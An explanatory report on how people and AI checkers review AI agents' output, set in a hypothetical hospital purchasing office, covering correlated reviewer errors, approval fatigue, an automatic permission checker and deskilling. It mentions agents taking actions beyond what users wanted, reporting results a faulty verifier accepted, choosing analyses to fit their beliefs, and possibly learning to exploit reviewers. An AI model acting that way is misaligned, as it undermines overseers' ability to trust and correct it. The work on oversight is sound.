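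Passing tests are stronger evidence, but only about what the tests cover. The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues often reviewed test results instead of the code because it was much quicker. One argued that nobody would need to read the code if people took full responsibility for the tests and the specification captured everything the customer wanted. The argument is sound, but its conditions are very hard to meet. For example, an automatic check in the purchasing office might confirm that 500 × $4.10 + $60 = $2,110 and still miss the overpayment.

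The test can also be faulty. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, describe agents that built software to calculate limits on the solutions of optimisation problems, and a separate program to verify those limits. The agents first reported verified results for 269 of 289 problems. In a later audit, agents found that the verifying program had accepted invalid steps, and only 188 results remained verified after a recheck. None of the withdrawn results turned out to be false, but their justification had failed. Gusev and Bernal Neira add that even a sound mechanical check can't show whether the agents proved or calculated the right thing.

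An agent's statement that it has checked its work gives a reviewer almost no reassurance, because agents almost always check. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), ten agents checked their work in 99.5% of cases after completing a candidate solution, yet many wrong solutions remained. When a check reported an error, it was right 93% of the time, but the agents repaired only about half of the errors they correctly detected. So a reviewer can ignore "I have verified this", but should follow up any problem the agent mentions, even one it says it has fixed.

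### The shortcuts developers take

Dhanorkar and colleagues found four shortcuts among developers, including relying on tests and treating a good plan as evidence of good work. They see these shortcuts as practical adaptations to more output than anyone can read, not as laziness. That seems fair, though even necessary shortcuts can let errors through.

Developers also skim. One read down a program's list of functions and asked whether each was needed, which is a quick way to find something large and out of place. The same developer compared the agent's explanation with its changes and felt reassured when they matched. But the agent had produced both, so the match shows only that it was consistent. Comparing the changes with the customer's original request would take a little longer and could reveal a misunderstanding.

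The riskiest shortcut is to trust the agent in unfamiliar areas. One developer who did not know a software library said they usually had to trust the model. Another released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the lines "looked legit". But a reviewer who does not know the language has little basis for judging what the code should look like, and may miss a mistake even after reading every line. Some developers were reassured when two agents agreed, though both might make the same mistake.

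Developers' review habits varied with the work. They let agents run freely on prototypes that nobody would rely on. One developer working on part of a larger system read and approved every line because colleagues made decisions based on how that code behaved.

### Deciding what to do with a doubt

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured how well people recognise bad advice from an AI after forming their own opinion. The EduPanel system scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos without help. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated how much they agreed with each, and could change their own scores.

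The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points, and they counted 26 of these as valid planted errors. They had warned the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that some scores were deliberately false. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors, meaning they gave them one of the two lowest agreement ratings. They also gave one of those ratings to 10% of the sound scores. They caught larger errors more often, finding 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point ones.

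If reviewers in the purchasing office had the same rates, most of their objections would be false alarms. They would object to about 18 of the 40 wrong proposals and to 96 of the 960 right ones, so fewer than one in six objections would be correct. If they rejected every proposal they doubted, 96 suppliers a week would wait for money they were owed. Reviewers who doubt a proposal should therefore check the sources before rejecting it. With an invoice, the answer is usually in the contract. Reviewers of invoices should catch more errors and raise fewer false alarms than the experts did, since teaching quality is partly a matter of taste and the experts agreed only moderately with each other.

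The experts seldom changed their own scores, revising 21% of them when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% when it was sound. Dong and colleagues conclude that people often recognise a bad output without acting on it. In this experiment, however, an expert who had already scored a video well was right to ignore a bad suggestion. The danger is greater in the purchasing office and the doctors' simulation, where the agent's version goes ahead unless the reviewer changes it, so a reviewer who suspects an error but clicks "approve" lets it through.

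The reviewer approves the proposal if the sources support it. If the sources contradict it, the reviewer corrects it when the right answer is clear, and otherwise rejects it and explains what is wrong. A reviewer who lacks the knowledge to judge should abstain and name someone who has it. One of the EduPanel videos placed the copying of DNA in the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they first scored it, although one commented that they did not know enough to judge. EduPanel flagged the mistake, and a biologist asked to review the video would have flagged it too.

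The reviewer should record the sources they opened along with their decision. For the glove invoice, the record could read, "Contract page 3 includes delivery, so I changed 'pay' to 'query'." A colleague can then check page 3.

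## Adding a second reviewer, human or AI

If a colleague checks page 3 of the contract after the first reviewer, they will probably reach the same conclusion about the delivery charge. The colleague can catch slips, such as a misread figure, but a second review doesn't help if the contract on file is an old version, because both people are relying on the same wrong page.

### The arithmetic of two reviewers

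Suppose two reviewers in the purchasing office each find 70% of errors, and the errors one misses are no harder than the rest for the other to find. The first misses 30% of errors and the second misses 30% of those, so together they miss 9%. Of the week's 40 wrong proposals, they would miss about 3.6, compared with 12 for a single reviewer.

Now suppose that 20% of the errors are invisible to both reviewers, perhaps because both rely on a price entry that is itself wrong. Each reviewer still finds 70% of all errors, which means 87.5% of the visible ones. The share that both miss is

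20% + 80% × 0.125² ≈ 21%

About 8.5 wrong proposals now get past both reviewers each week. The second reviewer stops 3.5 errors a week instead of 8.4, although each person's detection rate is unchanged. A third reviewer like the first two would stop less than one more error every two weeks, and adding more such reviewers would never catch the eight invisible errors.

A weaker second reviewer can leave fewer errors uncaught by working from a different source. If the second reviewer finds only half of all errors, but works from the signed contract and so misses different errors than the first reviewer does, six errors go uncaught instead of 8.5.

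Having a second person check everything would take another 60 hours a week. At 250 minutes saved per error caught, the second check would save 35 hours if the reviewers' errors were independent, and about 15 if they shared the blind spot. Under the search formula, one reviewer spending 7.2 minutes per proposal would find 91% of errors, the same as two independent reviewers spending 3.6 minutes each. The office should therefore reserve a second human check for cases where an error would be very serious, or where the second person knows or can see something the first can't.

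### When one reviewer copies another

Reviewers may also agree because one has seen the other's answer. In *Recursive Organization Improvement*, Wang (2026) uses a simulation to separate copying from shared errors. An agent proposes a yes-or-no answer, three other agents review it, and the majority decides. Each agent is correct 90% of the time on its own, and in a tenth of the tasks they are all correct or all wrong together. Reviewers who can see the proposal sometimes copy it.

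| | Reviewers never copy | Reviewers copy 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree with the proposal | 69.1% | 91.2% |
| All three agree, when the proposal is wrong | 10.1% | 59.6% |
| The majority decision is wrong | 3.5% | 9.6% |

With this much copying, four agents are barely more accurate than one. A manager who looked only at approvals would see agreement rise and might think the work had improved. If the reviewers commit to an answer before seeing the proposal, the error rate stays at 3.5%.

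When one agent proposes an answer and another reviews it, their answers alone don't show why they agree. Suppose the reviewer never copies, but the two agents are right or wrong together in 80% of tasks and err independently in the rest. They disagree in 3.6% of tasks. If all their errors are independent but the reviewer copies the proposal 80% of the time, they disagree just as often, and they agree on wrong answers just as often too. An office could distinguish the two cases by hiding the proposals from the reviewer on a sample of invoices. Disagreement would rise to 18% if the reviewer had been copying and stay at 3.6% if the agents shared errors. Hiding proposals is enough to prevent copying, but shared errors call for a different reviewer or a different source.

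Wang also looks for the best use of human judgement on a fixed budget. In one setting, people are wrong 20% of the time, twice as often as agents, and cost four times as much. If the agents' errors are independent, the best arrangement uses no people. One agent proposes an answer, six others judge the task without seeing it, and the majority is wrong in about 0.3% of tasks. If the agents always make the same errors, the six reviewers add nothing and the error rate is 10%. The best arrangement then has a person propose an answer, an agent judge the task without seeing it, and a second person decide if the two disagree. This lowers the error rate to 7.2%. The people improve the result despite being less accurate than the agents, because they make different mistakes.

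The simulation uses invented error rates and costs. It assumes that people err independently of one another and of the agents, and that whoever settles a disagreement never defers to an agent. Automation bias would make human judgement less valuable than it is in the simulation.

### Nine AI judges, about two votes

AI models share many errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. For each of the 1,000 questions, Kohli counted the answer that most of 100 people had given as correct. On 51 questions, all nine models were wrong. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such questions would have been less than one.

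To express the overlap as a number of independent votes, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Here *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 amount to 2.2 votes, and an unlimited number with the same correlation would amount to only 2.6.

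When all nine models gave the same answer, that answer was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. The majority was right on 72.0% of questions and the best single model on 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best model beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, although an office would need to know the right answers to identify that model. Choosing models from different developers barely helped, and asking them to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

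Many of the questions were ambiguous, so some of the "errors" were defensible minority opinions. But on the questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models still amounted to only 2.7 independent votes. The models are now several generations old. Newer models' errors may overlap less, although a 2025 analysis of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues, cited in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), found that larger and more accurate models had more highly correlated errors.

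Song tested something closer to office review, with 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material found a combined 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by a leading model from another company found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the other company's model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper model from a third company did no better than the original model. The origin of some of the same-model review records is also uncertain, which weakens the comparison.

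*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that models from one family tend to repeat each other's mistakes. It proposes giving the AI reviewer different evidence, a specification written by people, so that the reviewer can check against something outside the model. In the purchasing office, the signed contract can serve this purpose.

AI reviewers can also object too often. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes a test by Mahmud in which 12 current models reviewed matched pairs of correct and faulty hardware designs. Eleven missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but the models rejected from 2% to 59% of the correct ones. At those rates, the office's 960 correct proposals a week would produce between 19 and 566 false alarms, which people would spend between one and 34 hours dismissing at 3.6 minutes each. An office should therefore test an AI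 reviewer on proposals known to be correct as well as on wrong ones.

### AI checkers that helped people

In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) present a research system that saves a detailed record of its work, along with "audit agents" that answer questions about that record. They planted 36 errors in an agent-written paper about predicting the effects of protein mutations, then gave eight machine-learning researchers an hour each to find errors. Four, chosen at random, had the paper and the code but could not use AI. The other four also had the research record and an audit agent.

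| | Paper and code only | With the record and an audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Reports that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

The difference is striking, but with four people in each group, its true size is very uncertain. Even with help, people found only about a tenth of the planted errors. Reports that matched no planted error may still have been right, since the paper could have contained other mistakes. The experiment also can't separate the benefit of the audit agent from that of the extra records. People still had to check the agent's reports. One participant pointed to a figure that contradicted an error the agent had reported, and the agent withdrew it.

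A separate test suggests the records mattered a great deal. Queen and colleagues gave an AI auditor sets of 50 claims from a research report, half of them falsified. They scored the auditor on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards finding false claims and penalises flagging true ones. It scored 0.965 with the research record and 0.268 with only the report. The falsified claims contradicted the record by design, so the test doesn't show whether the auditor would notice a mistake in the record itself.

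Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report a much larger trial, in breast screening, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden to ordinary screening or AI-supported screening. In ordinary screening, two radiologists read each examination. In AI-supported screening, software determined whether one or two radiologists read each examination and helped them spot cancers.

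In the trial, screening with AI found 80.5% of breast cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Between screenings, doctors diagnosed 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. That difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's standard for showing that AI was not appreciably worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

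This trial is the best evidence that AI can improve a human reading workflow, though the AI often replaced the second reader rather than serving as an extra one. It tested the whole arrangement, so the results can't show how much of the gain came from directing radiologists' time and how much from helping them spot cancers. The software also hadn't produced the images it was checking, whereas an agent that reviews another agent's invoice proposals may make the same mistakes as the agent that wrote them.

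Access to a good AI adviser doesn't always improve people's work much. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The model is now very old, but its ability didn't limit the doctors, who scored well below it even when they could use it.

### Two reviewers reading the same summary

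*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) shows how a second reviewer can miss a fault that lies outside the material under review. The researchers gave AI agents opposing beliefs about questions such as whether coffee is good for health, then had them analyse the same data. Each agent tried 100 statistical models and chose one to report. Agents with opposing beliefs tended to report different, often opposite, conclusions.

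An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 reported analyses (86%). Three people with doctoral-level training in statistics also reviewed 40 of the analyses, and a majority of them passed 31 (78%). The AI agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40 (70%). This was moderate agreement, scoring 0.52 out of a possible 1 on a measure designed for cases where most items pass. The human reviewers agreed with one another less, at 0.30.

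The 70% agreement is little evidence that the AI and the people noticed the same faults. If the AI passed these 40 analyses at the same rate as the full set, two reviewers passing items at random, one at the AI's rate and one at the people's, would also agree about 70% of the time. A disagreement also doesn't show that the AI was wrong, since the experts often disagreed among themselves.

All the reviewers saw a summary of the chosen analysis but not the 99 alternatives, so they couldn't tell whether the agent had picked a result to suit its belief. Adding another expert without showing them the alternatives would not have solved this. In the purchasing office, an agent might find two glove prices and cite only the one that matches the invoice. Two reviewers who read its proposal would both see a correct citation, but a reviewer who searched the record for other glove prices could find the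 conflict.

### Setting up the second check

The office should first decide what the second reviewer will look at. If the first reviewer compares the proposal with the price entry, the second can start from the signed contract and the delivery note. A reviewer with different expertise helps when the documents aren't enough to decide. For example, a second buyer may confirm the price of an infusion pump, but a nurse who uses the pumps is more likely to notice that the supplier sent the wrong model.

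The second reviewer should record a judgement before seeing the first reviewer's decision and, if possible, before seeing the agent's proposal. This prevents copying, and the overlap between the errors found in two blind reviews can help the office estimate how many both missed. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which two radiologists judged each breast-screening examination without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was above a set level, the examination went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement worked better than ordinary double reading. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that, in the same study, one radiologist and the AI found at least about as many cancers as two radiologists.

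The office also needs to decide in advance what happens when reviewers disagree. Suppose two independent reviewers each object to 70% of wrong proposals and 10% of right ones. The 10% matches the false-alarm rate of the teaching experts in the EduPanel experiment.

| Rule | Wrong proposals stopped, of 40 | Right proposals stopped, of 960 |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 28 | 96 |
| Stop if either reviewer objects | 36 | 182 |
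| Stop only if both object | 20 | 10 |
| A third reviewer settles disagreements | 31 | 27 |

If both reviewers have to object, the office stops fewer errors than it would with one reviewer. Adding a third reviewer to settle disagreements works better on both counts than having only one, but the third reviewer would have to read about 190 disputed proposals a week. For invoices, the best rule is probably to check the contract whenever either reviewer objects, and to follow what it says. If no document can settle the question, the office should name a person to decide.

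A rule that applies only when reviewers disagree won't catch errors they share. The office should therefore also check a random sample of proposals that both reviewers approved, using a source neither of them used, such as a price list requested directly from the supplier. A third opinion based on the same documents could add errors. In Wang's simulation with heavy copying, about 6.5% of unanimously approved answers were wrong, while the human arbiter was wrong 20% of the time, so letting the arbiter overrule those answers would have made the results less accurate.

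## Keeping reviewers attentive, skilled and able to say no

A second reviewer with a different source helps only if both reviewers check carefully. An office can fill every review shift, put a name beside every approval and still stop few errors. Reviewers can become less attentive over a morning of sound proposals and lose skill over months in which the agent does the work. Some notice an error but lack the time to pursue it or the authority to refuse approval.

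### When approving becomes a habit

Anthropic's Claude Code has usually asked for permission before running a command or changing a file. Users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, according to Anthropic's announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). The company concludes that many people approve single prompts by reflex. This is approval fatigue, in which people facing a long run of requests stop paying close attention to them.

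A high approval rate is weak evidence of fatigue. In the purchasing office, reviewers who catch 28 of the week's 40 wrong proposals and reject nothing else approve 972 of 1,000, which is also 97%. The gap in approval rates between prompts and plans is hard to interpret too, because people often send back a safe plan when they want something different, but rarely have a reason to refuse a harmless command.

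Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point switched off approval prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off.

To measure attention directly, the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured, and they worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ever ran. The company also gave the same commands to its automatic checker, a language model that decides whether an action can go ahead.

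| | Checker blocked the command | Checker allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the checker caught 89%. Using both would have stopped only six more commands than the checker alone, because the testers refused only about 5% of the commands that the checker missed, a smaller share than they caught overall.

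Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed level. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve from the start, which would exaggerate the decline. The result still gives the purchasing office a reason to watch long sessions, since a reviewer who spends 3.6 minutes on each proposal finishes 50 in three hours.

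### A company testing its own product

Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result. It reports that business customers who use the checker ship about 25% more proposed code changes. Agents that run for hours without stopping are also easier to sell for large jobs. The vendor recorded the testers' decisions, but Anthropic commissioned the study, built the checker and chose what to publish.

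The design also favoured the checker. Testers had no code of their own to lose, so they had less reason to be careful than developers at work. The comparison included only dangerous commands, so a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

An earlier test makes that last problem less worrying. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the checker blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions, but let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

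Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of sessions with the checker. These sessions were not a random sample, a language model graded them, and people who chose the checker may have been doing different work.

The testers' low stakes do not easily explain such a wide gap in the experiment. Even if real developers caught dangerous commands at three times the testers' rate, they would catch only 41% of them. People who answer constant prompts probably miss most of the dangerous ones. How much better the checker is will remain uncertain until someone without a stake in it repeats the comparison. Anthropic itself still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

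### Asking for fewer and better decisions

| Remedy | In the purchasing office | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer requests | Nobody approves each match between an invoice and an order | Errors in those steps go ahead |
| Approval of plans | A reviewer approves the agent's list of checks for 120 glove invoices | A gap in the list affects all 120 |
| Limited permissions | The payment system refuses any change of bank details by the agent | People widen limits that slow them down |
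| Automatic screening | A checker holds back payments that conflict with the contract | The checker may share the agent's mistakes |

Limited permissions are the only remedy here that doesn't require anyone's attention when the agent acts, so the purchasing office should use them to block anything the agent should never do. Keeping permissions narrow is difficult. About half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules that let some system commands run without an approval prompt, and many of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. Anthropic now ignores the broadest rules while its checker is on. Someone who doesn't process invoices should control the agent's permissions, because they have less to gain from loosening them.

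Approving a plan gives the reviewer something substantial to decide. If an agent's plan for checking invoices says "compare quantity and unit price with the contract", the reviewer can see from that one line that it omits delivery charges. A reviewer who looked only at individual invoices would have to notice the omission every time a supplier added a charge. Reviewers who approve the plan still need to inspect some finished invoices.

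Two features of Anthropic's automatic screening are worth copying. The checker sees the user's requests and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. When Anthropic included the explanations and the results from the agent's tools, the checker did worse. The software also returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so a person who then receives a request knows that something unusual has happened.

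When reviewers get fewer, riskier requests, they also find errors in a larger share of them. In the purchasing office, the agent is wrong on one in eight of the 200 riskier invoices, compared with one in 25 overall. Three people sharing the work could spend the first two hours of each day on these invoices and leave the ordinary ones for later, when a lapse in attention would matter less.

### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

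A tired reviewer may recover overnight, but lost skill takes longer to rebuild. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents weakens the abilities that supervision requires.

The argument begins with the fact that nobody can test in advance everything an agent might do, so someone has to judge its actions while it works. That person has to know the task, follow what the agent is doing and look for evidence that it is wrong. People keep these abilities by using them, but an agent takes over much of the work that would exercise them. Reviewers then depend more on fluent explanations, passing test results and the agent's own account, and become less able to notice when these are misleading.

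This is close to Bainbridge's argument about industrial operators, but Mitchell and colleagues add a feedback loop. Developers often train or evaluate AI systems using people's approvals. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training can favour agents that produce more of that kind of output, which makes careful review even harder. An office that doesn't share its approvals with a developer won't contribute to this loop, but it may still buy an agent shaped by other people's approvals.

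The argument is plausible, but most of the evidence for it is indirect. It includes studies of people who used AI to write or make decisions, developers' accounts of their own boredom, and early findings on brain activity during essay writing. These don't measure what happens to someone who supervises agents for a year.

One objection is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for someone to read, while an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a long plan, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. These are good reasons to expect people to adapt slowly, but they don't show that people will fail to adapt.

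Others think that better explanations and logs would solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that people need sound judgement to use an explanation, and that a persuasive one can increase misplaced trust. Better displays also can't relieve fatigue or teach someone an unfamiliar job. In browser experiments by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a new display hardly changed people's accuracy, which supports these objections.

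A more radical objection is that well-trained agents will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has shown this, and that safety rules require oversight now. They add that agents trained on people's approval can learn to exploit people's weaknesses, and that users often want conflicting things. Their reply is strongest for decisions about what an organisation wants, such as whether to keep a fragile supplier in business, and weaker for recognisable dangers, where Anthropic's checker already did much better than people.

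### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The most direct evidence on loss of skill comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced software in late 2021 to spot adenomas. The software was on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did many examinations without it.

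In the three months before the software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after it arrived, the rate was 22.4% among 648 patients examined without the software. The true fall could plausibly be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study compared two periods, so anything else that changed between them could have caused the fall. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. But the total number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Poland had suspended a screening programme, which left the clinics free to take more patients from their waiting lists. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), the AI researcher Venet Osmani suggests that the extra work may have caused the fall. Busier doctors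 may have examined patients more quickly, and Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, when they do most of their looking.

The results with the software on also fit that explanation. Doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of 734 patients, lower than the rate before the software arrived, although that difference could be chance. Heavier workloads or lower-risk patients would have reduced detection both with and without the software. If lost skill was the cause, the software made up for only about half of the loss. In a review, Sánchez found direct evidence of declining clinical skill only in this study, and treats the result as an early signal.

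A Norwegian trial had a different result. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of similar software. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp (a growth of any kind) at least 5 millimetres across.

| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
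|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last periods. But the trial could have missed a modest loss, especially because three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period. The less experienced doctors may also have improved over time, which could have hidden some loss.

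The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the software, while the Polish doctors still used it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the loss may be temporary. Alternatively, the Polish doctors may have kept their skill but looked less carefully on days without the software. The purchasing office would need to know which happened, because practice can restore skill but won't necessarily make anyone more attentive. Spotting a growth on a moving image is also very different from checking an invoice, so neither study shows how quickly a buyer's skill would fade.

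### Practice, rotation and training juniors

To preserve skill, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI. To limit fatigue, they recommend enforced breaks and rotation, either between tasks or between assisted and unassisted work. These measures don't depend on reviewers noticing their own tiredness, but there is little evidence on how well they work for people who supervise agents.

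The Polish study is also a reason for caution about rotation. The clinics already alternated between days with and without the software, and detection without it still fell. If doctors did lose skill, some unaided work was not enough to prevent it. People who practise without the software may not improve if they never learn what they missed, so they should be shown the right answers afterward.

In the purchasing office, each of three reviewers could handle five invoices a week from scratch. They would record a decision, then compare it with the agent's proposal and the contract. If an invoice takes 15 minutes by hand, this would take just under four hours a week in total. If that time came out of the office's 60 hours of review, about one more error would be missed each week, according to the search formula, but the office would get 15 judgements that the agent had not influenced. Some of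 these invoices should be unusual ones, because an agent is more likely to need help with them.

Rotation also has a drawback, because someone who moves from pumps to gloves may not know that the glove supplier often adds a delivery charge. The office can limit this problem by rotating reviewers within a small group that knows the same suppliers. A reviewer who has checked proposals all morning could also spend the afternoon phoning suppliers about disputed invoices, both for a change of task and to stay familiar with why invoices go wrong.

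Juniors, by contrast, may never learn to do the work at all. The evidence from colonoscopy is fairly encouraging. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps with the software, though the gain did not clearly last. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who had trained with and without such software. Those who had trained with it did better on quality measures when they later worked independently, but the study looked back at the records of only six doctors.

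Software that marks a spot on a screen leaves the trainee to carry out the examination, but an agent can process a whole invoice. A new buyer should therefore handle a few dozen invoices alone before seeing any of the agent's proposals. For the next few weeks, the buyer could write down a decision before opening each proposal and go through any differences with a senior colleague. The office should let the buyer approve payments alone only once they can explain why a proposal is wrong.

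### What the law asks of human oversight

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the official text of the EU AI Act's rule on human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as some of those used in hiring, education and credit. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The purchasing office is unlikely to count as a high-risk user, but it could apply the same list.

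| What overseers must be able to do | In the purchasing office |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions | Reviewers know that the agent often misreads scanned delivery notes |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Reviewers know how many errors earlier reviewers missed |
| Interpret the output correctly | Reviewers know that "price matches" covers only the unit price |
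| Disregard, override or reverse the output | A reviewer can refuse a payment without asking the manager |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | Anyone on shift can suspend the agent's payments |

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Neither rule applies to high-risk systems yet. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed these obligations. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated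 products. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready.

The rule on automation bias may achieve little by itself. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act concentrates on suppliers and doesn't deal adequately with design and working conditions as causes of the bias. It also questions how anyone could enforce a duty to make people aware of the bias. Awareness doesn't give reviewers more time if they have only 3.6 minutes per invoice.

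### Making refusal possible

A reviewer's right to refuse is worth little if using it damages their standing. At the rates from the EduPanel experiment, reviewers would object to 18 wrong proposals and 96 right ones each week. A manager who counts only delayed payments would notice the 96 mistaken objections but not the time saved by the other 18. Each error caught saves 250 minutes, so the average objection saves about 39 minutes, not counting the time needed to settle it. Settling an objection by comparing the invoice with the contract takes much less time than that, so the office should welcome objections even when most are wrong.

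Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing productivity targets that discourage careful review, and keeping reviewers separate from anyone who benefits when an output passes. In the purchasing office, a buyer whose bonus depends on fast payments should not approve them. A reviewer's refusal also has to take effect in the software, and in four of the public workflows that Deng and colleagues tested, it did not.

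A reviewer can be blamed for an error they had no real power to stop. Suppose a hospital pays $40,000 for infusion pumps and a nurse then finds that the supplier sent the wrong model. The log shows the reviewer's name beside an approval. It doesn't show that the delivery note had no model number, that the manager allowed 3.6 minutes for the check, or that the manager had complained about late payments the week before. Anyone who reads only the log will probably blame the reviewer.

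Yet by setting the review time, the manager accepted that about 12 errors a week would get past review. Nobody knows beforehand which 12, but each will have a reviewer's name on it. Mitchell and colleagues see a similar imbalance between AI companies and their users. Companies tell users to check outputs for mistakes but give them few practical ways to do it, which leaves users with nearly all of the burden.

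When an error gets past review, the office should first find out whether the reviewer could have seen it in the documents provided. If not, whoever chose those documents or maintains the record is at fault. If the error was visible but finding it would have taken 20 minutes the reviewer didn't have, the person who set the workload is responsible. If the reviewer objected and the manager overruled them, the manager is responsible. The reviewer is at fault if they had the information, time and authority to stop the payment but approved it without looking. The office can tell these cases apart later if it saves the time available, the documents opened and any objection alongside each approval.

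## Correcting an output so that the error does not return

The purchasing office's reviewers catch 28 of the 40 wrong proposals each week. For each one they catch, they can correct only that proposal, or they can also address the cause of the agent's error.

### One misread invoice

A syringe supplier prints the customer's account balance on the last line of its invoices. One invoice is for $1,800, but the hospital still owes $800 from the month before, so the last line shows $2,600. The agent follows its instructions to take the amount from the last line and proposes to pay $2,600. A reviewer spends 10 minutes comparing the invoice with the order and changing the amount to $1,800.

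The hospital pays the right amount, but the instruction stays the same. If the supplier sends two such invoices a week, the agent will misread 20 in the next ten weeks. The office's reviewers usually catch 70% of errors, so they will correct 14 and let six overpayments through. Each correction takes 10 minutes and each overpayment takes 260, so the mistake will take up about 28 hours of the office's time. Reviewers would probably learn to watch this supplier, which would reduce the overpayments, but they would still make the same edit twice a week.

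Changing the instruction to "use the amount charged on this invoice, not the account balance" might take an hour, including a few tests.

### What each kind of correction costs

| Correction | Cost for the syringe invoice | Effect on later invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the output | 10 minutes, every time | None, unless someone uses the edit to find the cause |
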